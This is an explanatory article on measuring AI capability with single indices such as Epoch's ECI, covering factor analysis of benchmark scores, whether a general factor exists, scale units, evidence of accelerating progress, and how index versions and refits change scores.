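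The rule only partly protects against selective reporting. Model X would not qualify with only its three best results, but if its developer added the fourth best, 45%, X would get an index score of about 152.5, which is still 2.5 points too high.

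## Testing whether one number is enough

A specialist model with enough results can get an ECI score, but the score hides its specialty. How much a single score hides depends on how many separate abilities the benchmarks measure. A single number loses very little if AI models differ in only one ability, but if they differ in several, two models with the same score may be good at quite different work. To count the abilities, researchers have borrowed principal component analysis and factor analysis, which psychologists use on human tests.

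### How the two methods work

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many benchmark scores with a few weighted sums. The analyst first rescales every benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across AI models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. With twelve benchmarks, a component with an eigenvalue of 6 accounts for half of the total variance.

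When every pair among *n* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the first eigenvalue is

λ₁ = 1 + (n − 1)r.

The twelve benchmarks that Zhu took from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard had an average correlation of 0.79. For that average, the formula gives a first eigenvalue of about 9.7, or 81% of the variance, and Zhu found 9.53, or 79.4%. A first component that explains 80% of the variance is therefore mostly the average correlation in another form, and it isn't additional evidence that a general ability exists.

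Factor analysis divides each benchmark's scores into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part of its own. If one benchmark has an odd answer format that lowers some models' scores, that effect belongs in the benchmark's own part. PCA doesn't separate the two parts, so the effect can alter the components. According to Kearns, PCA implicitly assumes that benchmarks have no errors of their own. Factor analysis is therefore better suited to questions of validity, but with either method the analyst still has to decide how many components or factors to keep.

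### Why studies find different numbers of factors

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

The first study to apply factor analysis to language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors across 29 models. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The sample was small, and Kearns points out that the factor model's fit fell short of the usual standards in social science.

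A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 open models. They expected to find abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. According to Kearns, they could not get that structure to fit the data acceptably. They settled on one general factor that affected every test and a narrower one for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

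Later studies have found different numbers of factors. Zhu cites work by Maimon and colleagues that found eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in data from Artificial Analysis.

| Study | AI models | Tests | Factors kept | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
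| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of total variance |

The studies used different models and tests, but the number of factors found also depends on the rule for keeping them. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. Parallel analysis compares the real eigenvalues with those from random data. The analyst generates unrelated random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, repeats this many times, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue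 is higher than 95% of the random ones.

The two rules can give different results. When Krakauer analyzed six benchmarks with only nine AI models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that component, but Krakauer dropped it because random data of the same size often have a second eigenvalue that large, and the cutoff in the parallel analysis was 1.92. In Zhu's data, both rules kept one factor, while a third method, the Bayesian information criterion, selected four. That method compares how well statistical models fit and penalizes them for extra parameters. When benchmarks are this highly correlated, it tends to keep factors that account for very little of the variance.

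Sample size also affects how many factors an analysis finds. With 96 models and 12 benchmarks, the cutoff for the first eigenvalue in a parallel analysis is about 1.8. With thousands of models and 19 tests, as in Kearns's study, it is about 1.1, so the method can detect much smaller factors. A large sample may therefore yield five factors and a small sample just one, even if the AI models in both have the same abilities. A dominant factor also doesn't rule out others. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis supported up to three.

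### A component that separates Claude from other models

Epoch AI justifies using a single index partly on the grounds that different benchmarks rank models similarly. It sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how each pair ranked the models they had in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding too. A single pair can be weak evidence, though, because some pairs have only five models in common. The median correlation for all pairs was 0.73, and with five models, a correlation of that size has a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.98.

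Even a gap as small as the one between 0.79 and 0.68 could reflect a second ability. Suppose twelve benchmarks form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.79 within each group and 0.68 between them. The first component then accounts for 75% of the variance, and the second has an eigenvalue of 0.87. With a sample like Zhu's, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both discard the second component, even though the example was built with two groups. When these rules keep one factor, any others are small or hard to detect, but they may still exist.

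Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, looked for a second component in the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its largest weights were all positive, on benchmarks ranging from science questions to software engineering. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had large positive weights on tests of computer use and other agentic work, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

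This fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding. A high score on the second component means that a model is better at agentic tasks than at mathematics and vision, relative to its general level, but it could still be good at mathematics. PCA requires the second component to be uncorrelated with the first, so if all the weights in the first are positive, some in the second must be negative.

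PCA also needs a complete table, so Burnham imputed the missing scores. He used benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, taking each model's best result across its reasoning settings. He then converted the scores to log-odds and filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, weighted toward the closest. This gives an unusual model ordinary scores wherever it has gaps, which would hide a second ability. But if the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, imputation copies the family's profile from one to the next and could exaggerate it. Repeating the analysis with only measured scores, on fewer models and benchmarks, would show whether the component depends on the imputed ones.

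### How much of the general factor is release date

Newer models beat older ones on almost everything, so any two benchmarks will agree if the models span enough years. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two the same way. Another of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

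Zhu measured the effect of release date on more recent models. His snapshot of the leaderboard contained 548 model configurations. Of these, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to enter the study, and the main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data and reported the two tests that failed.

The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Zhu calculated this percentage from a three-factor model, even though parallel analysis supported only one factor, because a single factor would account for 100% by definition. The percentage also depends on other choices, and rose to 94.5% when he used ranks instead of scores.

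Release date predicted about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then estimated each benchmark's trend over time, subtracted it from the scores and repeated the factor analysis on the remainder. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, which includes zero. The drop was larger, at 24.1 points, when each of the 89 models had a single entry instead of separate entries for its effort settings.

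Krakauer did a similar analysis of 19 models on five older benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance before he removed the time trend and 77% afterward. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average. A dominant factor remained in both studies, so a model that scores higher than expected for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others.

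Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialize. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. However, each period had only seven models with complete results. Saturation could also have caused the drop, because correlations fall when benchmarks approach saturation and the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods.

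His evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another is also partly an artifact of his method. Removing a first component with nearly equal weights forces what is left of each model's five scores to add up to about zero. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, whatever the models are like. He found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, so the average is not evidence of trade-offs. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), while school arithmetic and hard science questions were negatively correlated (−0.80).

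### Whether more factors predict better

Zhu was mainly interested in four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as office tasks and banking workflows. If they measured something distinct, they should have formed their own factor after the date adjustment, but parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three, all four benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, also loaded mainly on that factor, and more strongly than two of the work benchmarks, so "economic ability" would be a doubtful name for it.

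Zhu then tested whether several factors predict scores better than one number does. He hid one benchmark, summarized the other eleven, and used the summary to predict the hidden scores. He repeated the factor analysis for each group of test models, leaving out that group's scores, so that the hidden scores could not influence the predictions.

The plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in the four work benchmarks, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 in standardized units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from about 7.1 points to 6.5. The improvement is real but small, and was slightly larger on the eight academic benchmarks than on the four work ones.

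These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients. A second linear method gave similar results. In two methods based on decision trees, however, using the three factors instead of the single average increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result is more credible because the tree methods were less accurate than the linear ones even with the single average, and 96 models is a small sample for them. Still, someone who had tried only decision trees would have concluded that one number was better.

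The test also leaves related benchmarks in place. When Zhu hid one terminal benchmark, the other eleven included another from the same series. Part of the three factors' advantage could come from these related pairs, so the result doesn't show that the factors would help with an entirely new kind of work. Hiding all four work benchmarks at once would be a harder test, and Zhu acknowledges that he did not run it.

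Zhu recommends that benchmark builders run both kinds of test. If a new benchmark forms its own factor and the richer method also predicts its scores better, it probably adds a new construct. If it passes only the prediction test, it shares some finer structure with existing benchmarks. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress again. Given these results, an index maker could sensibly keep the single score and publish the benchmark scores next to it.

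### Model size and the top of the ranking

Two studies of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025, looked at other causes of a general factor. Kearns used 19 reasoning tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and a model's parameter count predicted nearly half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.474). He concluded that the factor was a proxy for model size.

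The evidence that model size explains the correlation between tasks is mixed. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the agreement but far from all. He also built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and there the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But he had also put the scores on a log-odds scale, and a version with the new scale and no size term gave almost the same split, so the change of scale was enough to break up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar change of scale had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%. Because a factor's share of the variance is so sensitive to the choice of scale, a change in that share is poor evidence about what causes the factor.

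*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divided the variation in more than 4,000 models' scores among several sources. Differences between benchmarks, mainly in difficulty, made up 43%. The contributor (whoever submitted the model) accounted for about 9%, the model's architecture for 4% and the type of tuning for 2%. The rest came from combinations of these and from unexplained variation. Benchmark difficulty doesn't affect the ranking when every model takes the same tests. Without it, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the remaining variation, probably because contributors differ in their training data and tuning methods.

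The same study compared six possible structures linking abilities to answers on individual questions. A structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark did best overall, and it predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. A more flexible version, which let the separate factors correlate, matched the existing data slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, a sign of overfitting. But the separate factors may not correspond neatly to skills, because flexible structures still fitted well after Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

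The choice between a total score and a general factor matters most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.86, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. But only one of the models in the top 1%, which would be about 40 models, stayed there. Their estimates also adjusted for size, tuning and contributor, so the separate abilities are not the only cause of the changes in rank. The leaderboard also contained many variants of the same few base models. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a general factor to justify claims about which model is best.

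### Adding human test-takers

A single capability score works less well when the test-takers are more varied. Most people solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI easily but do little better than chance on GPQA, and many AI models show the opposite pattern. The ECI's formula cannot reproduce both results, because it gives the test-taker with the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark. Any capability score it gives an average person will therefore badly mispredict their result on one of the two tests.

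Researchers outside Epoch have extended the ECI to use four abilities instead of one. Their version includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. Each benchmark has four weights, one per ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities based on the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

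The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. On science, the leading models in August 2026 scored above every human level, though this may reflect how much they remember more than their ability to do research. On fluid intelligence, they scored above the average person but below experts. Comparing AI with people using one number would average these two results, so it wouldn't accurately describe either.

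But the data alone did not determine the four axes. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit produced different axes. To make the runs agree, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a family will probably improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the leading models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The legacy axis has even weaker support, because nobody had run its main benchmarks on recent models.

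The number of abilities that a set of benchmarks reveals therefore depends on which models or people take them. AI models built in similar ways and trained on similar data may differ mostly along one dimension, while a group that includes people does not. If a developer released a model with a very different profile, the ECI might need a second dimension even if its benchmarks stayed the same.

### Deep and contingent explanations

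Burnham describes two possible reasons for the general factor among AI models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers do all of that work at the same time because customers want models that can do many things.

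Progress in AI has sometimes been confined to one task and sometimes spread across many. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next piece of text, improved at many language tasks that specialized systems had dominated.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical *g*, which is the first component of a set of tests, from a psychological *g* that would cause the scores. In several theories, the statistical *g* exists but the psychological *g* does not. In Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory, each test draws on many small mental processes, and tests correlate because they share some of those processes. If each of two tests draws at random on 60% of a large number of equally important, independent processes, their scores will correlate at about 0.6, though no single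 process is general. The same could be true of language models, since very different tasks may draw on overlapping parts of the training data.

A numerical example shows how easily separate abilities can produce a general factor. Suppose that twelve benchmarks measure twelve unrelated abilities, and that developers raise each one by 20 points a year. Individual models also differ randomly from this trend on each benchmark, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

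r = trend variance / (trend variance + random variance).

If the models' release dates are spread evenly over three years, the trend variance is 300 and the random variance is 64. The correlation is then 0.82, and the first component accounts for 84% of the total variance. This is slightly more than Zhu found, even though no ability affects more than one benchmark in this contingent world.

In this example, comparing only models released within six months of each other removes most of the effect of release date. The correlation between benchmarks falls to 0.12, and the first component's share of the variance falls to 19%. Benchmark scores correlate far more strongly among real models released close together, but this could be because developers differ in money, computing power and staff, and a well-funded developer can be ahead on every benchmark. If these differences shift all of a model's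 scores by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 12 points across models, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance within six months. It would still account for 72% if the release-date trend were removed completely.

A dominant factor that survives a date adjustment is therefore compatible with a contingent world, where separate abilities improve together. A factor that weakens after the adjustment does not rule out a deep world, where there is one general ability. That ability also rises over time, so subtracting the time trend removes some of it. Kearns's adjustment for size has the same limitation, since making a model larger could raise a general ability or improve many separate ones. Zhu acknowledges that strong positive correlations are equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve together.

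Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for a contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, because a general ability should make such data less necessary. But he notes that this training could transfer well to other tasks, which would make the spending compatible with a deep world.

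### Experiments that could separate them

Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. Epoch's puzzles from a secret game come close to being such a benchmark. Improvement over time isn't enough to show the link, since newer models might have been trained on more games of every kind. A better test would check whether, among models released at about the same time, those with higher ECI scores also do better on the new task. Even then, a developer's models might do better only because their training data was more varied. Burnham mentions two further difficulties. Outsiders can't be sure that a task is unusual because they don't know what was in the training data, and benchmarks on which top models do badly attract the most attention.

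*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* provides another source of tasks, a set of tests of distinct, basic cognitive skills. In the paper's factor analysis, ten popular benchmarks all depended strongly on the same factor, and these tests are meant to differ from those benchmarks.

A controlled training experiment would give more direct evidence. A developer could give one copy of a model extra training in a single domain, such as coding. A second copy would get the same amount of general training, so that any difference between the two comes from the subject of the training and not the amount. The developer would then test both copies in coding and in unrelated domains.

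The ECI's formula gives the scores we would expect in a purely deep world. Suppose the model starts at 50% on two benchmarks, one in coding and one in biology, both with slopes of 0.1. If the extra training raises the coding score to 73%, a gain of 10 ECI points, the biology score should also rise to 73%. In a purely contingent world, the biology score would stay at 50%. If it rose to 55%, a gain of about 2 ECI points, the transfer from coding to biology would be 20%. Measuring transfer between many pairs of domains would show which abilities are really linked, and the results could well lie between Burnham's two worlds.

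Kearns suggests another kind of intervention, altering the circuits inside a model that seem to produce a capability. If researchers could disable a model's mathematical ability without affecting its other scores, at least that ability would be separate. A fall in every score would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have damaged something basic, such as the model's ability to read the questions.

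## Comparing scores across versions and years

An index could mislead readers about progress even if one ability explained every benchmark score, because ranking models is much easier than measuring how far apart they are.

The claim "model B outranks model A" needs only an ordinal scale, on which a higher number means a stronger model. "B is ten points ahead" is informative only on an interval scale, where ten points stand for the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. "Progress has sped up" also needs an interval scale, because it compares gains from different parts of the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that current measures of AI roughly support rankings but not the other two claims.

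### One series, three trends

Suppose the best available model gains ten index points every year. The table uses the ECI's formula to show the expected results on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1.

| Year | Index score | Benchmark score | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 160 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 170 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 180 | 95% | 20 |
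| 5 | 190 | 98% | 55 |
| Trend | Steady | Slowing | Accelerating |

The five models rank the same in every column, and only the spacing differs. A reader would conclude from the percentages that AI was running out of room to improve, but from the last column that its growth was explosive. We can't tell from the test results which column is closest to capability.

METR's time horizons are a real example. Lewis notes that the horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were the right unit of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing. Epoch AI reports that the same update raised the ECI score by 5 points, compared with 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

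Some claims about time depend only on how models rank. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, fell between GPT-5.4 (released in March) and GPT-5.5 (released in April) on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. It was therefore six to seven months behind. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that estimate, as long as the order of the three models is right.

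### Where the ECI gets its units

The choice of anchors (Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150) affects only how the scale is labelled. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and converting that to 150 is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero is also arbitrary, so scores of 150 and 130 do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

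The logistic curve determines the spacing between models. On any one benchmark, a gap of *g* points multiplies a model's odds (the share of credit it earns divided by the share it misses) by e^(αg), where α is the benchmark's slope. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper curve. Under this formula, the multiplier is the same at every level, so on WeirdML ten points take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

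If all benchmarks had the same slope, as in the Rasch model, a gap would mean the same thing on every benchmark. Lewis thinks an index maker might be able to assemble such a set, though with difficulty. Even then, the units would measure how well models answer test questions, which may not increase at the same rate as their capability.

All of this assumes that the logistic curve is right, which the data can't confirm. Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 and 0.864). Going from 80% to 90% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but twice the gain on the logistic curve. If each benchmark's curve could have a different shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

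How much the choice of curve matters depends on the claim. Lewis considers it a fairly minor problem for the broad picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their own ranks. A chart covering several years would look much the same with another curve, but the relative size of two particular gaps could change.

The original fit made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the later jump had impressed many users less. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues attributed this mismatch to the many notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the change feel gradual, and to the small amount of data behind the oldest models' scores. Lewis himself thinks the distances are products of the statistical model and were never likely to match people's impressions. Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the ECI as linear and says that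 a change in its slope indicates faster or slower progress.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting two joined straight lines to the scores of frontier models. The lines fit best when they met in April 2024. Frontier scores rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterward, or very roughly 8 and 16 points a year on the current ECI scale. The second slope was 1.95 times the first, just short of the factor of 2 that they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

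They also tried the method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

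In a later analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI again found a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The analysis used only 17 frontier models, so the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two growth rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also compared its two-line fit only with a single straight line, so it could not distinguish a sudden break from smooth acceleration.

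Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including exponential ones, to early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. The paper found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted later scores well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

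WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's format may be the reason, since models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not been training them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models intensively. Epoch warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

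By September 2026, Epoch's estimates were 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The difference between the 14 and the earlier 15.5 isn't evidence that progress had slowed, because the earlier estimate covered every frontier model after a certain date, not just reasoning models, and Epoch had since refitted the index.

### Benchmarks written for current models

Lewis's main objection is that benchmark makers respond to the models they test. They write tasks that are hard but not impossible for today's best models, in areas where those models are starting to do well. An AI index therefore changes in response to what it measures, much as if a thermometer were redesigned each time the weather changed.

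Researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around the time reasoning models appeared. Suppose that models had always improved by 6 points a year on older kinds of test and by 16 points a year on reasoning tests. If the index behaves like a weighted average, and the share of reasoning tests rises from 20% to 80%, its growth rises from 8 to 14 points a year. This change is close to the one Epoch found, even though models improve no faster than before on either kind of test.

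Lewis's evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. The ECI corrects for slope, but the correction is reliable only if every benchmark follows the same type of curve. Otherwise, some of the steepness of the new tests could show up as faster progress by the models.

He thinks the same thing may have happened to METR's time horizons. METR's test suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the trend steepens around when models mastered the short ones. Epoch cites METR's acceleration as consistent with its own, but the two measures would also agree if they shared the same flaw. The measure that didn't accelerate, WeirdML, is a single test that stayed the same throughout.

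Lewis rightly calls this evidence far from conclusive. Even if newer benchmarks are steeper, the ECI could be handling them correctly. Reasoning models also changed how developers build AI, which makes a real acceleration plausible. But the simulations by Ho and colleagues don't rule out the objection, because they assumed that benchmark difficulty rises in a straight line whatever the models do. There is good evidence that the ECI began to rise faster in 2024, but weaker evidence that AI capability in general did.

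A stronger test would use the same benchmarks for the whole period and repeat the analysis with a different curve. But few benchmarks are easy enough for a 2023 model and hard enough for a 2026 one. Showing that the ranking of models stays the same would not be enough. Zhu concludes from his price study that a stable leaderboard does not justify economic statistics built on benchmarks.

### New scores for old models

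Index scores also change when the publisher changes the index. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of the AA Index, which used a newer AI model to grade three of the tests and fixed grading errors in another. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model. The firm restated all its published results, so its own leaderboard stayed consistent, but scores quoted in earlier press articles no longer match it.

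Scores from before and after a larger update can't be compared directly. Version 5, announced on October 27, added two benchmarks and upgraded three others, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026).

| Model | AA Index version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1.1 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 58 |
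| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 65 |

The last score is from *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Comparing scores across versions can get even the ranking wrong. A reader who ignored the versions would conclude that Claude Opus 5 was much stronger than GPT-6 Astra and only slightly weaker than Claude Fable 5.2, but the ECI puts Opus 5 at about 162, Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both scored on version 5, so Fable 5.2's 7-point lead is a fair comparison.

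The ECI changes more gradually. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of other models whose own results haven't changed. The next table compares the scores from Epoch's two analyses of the frontier.

| Model | Data to December 2025 | September 1, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
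| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 146.5 | +1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points in the first analysis and trailed it slightly in the second. Both leads were well within the margin of error. GPT-5 is always set at 150, and DeepSeek-V3.2's distance from it shrank from 5.4 points to 3.5. New data could explain these changes, but the first analysis also included models from before 2023 and listed many models at a single effort setting, which could have contributed.

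The anchors can also change other models' scores. Suppose a refit finds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 5% closer together than before. Epoch still publishes them 20 points apart, so all other distances grow by about 5%, as do estimates of points gained per year. Epoch says it may also choose new anchors.

Epoch switched to the Bayesian method on November 4, 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Before the switch, on October 23, Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place at 169, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. A week after the switch, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart still had Astra at 169, and they said that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 had moved by only about 1 point on average. The new method also let them estimate a 99% chance that Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% chance that it was more capable than Opus 5.5, which is more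 informative than a tie between two rounded scores.

The same newsletter announced Fable 5.2's record of 174 and described it as above trend, though "just one data point". Epoch's September trend line, extended to the release date, gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174, so the record is at the top of the expected range. But the trend was calculated with the old method and the record with the new one, and Tim H found that the new method is sensitive to how perfect scores are treated. Epoch would need to recalculate the trend with the new method to say how far above it Fable 5.2 is.

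### Keeping a series comparable

Publishers can prevent most of these errors. Every score should carry a version number, as in "63 on version 4.1.1". An index that is refitted continuously, like the ECI, also needs a date on each score and a public archive of past fits, so that readers can check whether a model improved on its rivals or the scale changed.

When the benchmarks change, the publisher should run a group of models on both the old and the new version. A new version can stretch the scale as well as shift it, so GPT-6 Astra's rise from 53 to 57 is not enough reason to add 4 points to every old score. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on the old version and 35, 47 and 59 on the new one. The first loses 5 points and the last loses 1, because a gap of 10 points on the old version becomes a gap of 12 on the new one. Two models would be enough to estimate the shift and the stretch,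 and the third shows whether a straight-line conversion works. The group should include weak and strong models from several developers, since new tests may favor some companies' models over others.

The best solution is to rescore every old model under the new rules. This is easy if only the grader has changed and the publisher has kept the models' answers. New tasks require running the models again, which may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn an old model. In that case the publisher should show a break in the chart instead of joining the two lines.

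## Judging agreement between indices

Another way to check an index is to compare it with indices that other people built. The best-known ones agree closely. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, found a correlation of 0.934 between the ECI and Arena Elo across 53 models (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962). *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the AA Index with six other measures on 20 models from ten companies: Arena Elo, a version of Arena Elo that adjusts for writing style, the ECI, GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis's Coding Index and the models' release dates. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* fitted an IRT model to Artificial Analysis's benchmark results and compared the resulting scale with the firm's hand-weighted index.

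| Measures | AI models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ECI and Arena Elo | 53 | 0.92 |
| AA Index and Arena Elo | 20 | 0.75 |
| AA Index and AA Coding Index | 20 | 0.97 |
| AA Index and GPQA Diamond | 15 | 0.97 |
| AA Index and the IRT scale | Subsets of 733 | 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the index version |

The smaller samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 20 models, a rank correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.90. Even the ECI and Arena Elo, which are highly correlated, would put about one in eight pairs of models in opposite orders if their scores roughly follow a bell curve.

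### The case for counting agreement as evidence

Different groups produce these measures, using different methods. The ECI, for example, summarizes benchmark scores, while Arena Elo summarizes people's votes. A wrong answer in a benchmark's key can't affect how people vote, and a charming writing style doesn't help a model answer multiple-choice science questions. When such different methods rank the same model higher, the simplest explanation is that it is more capable.

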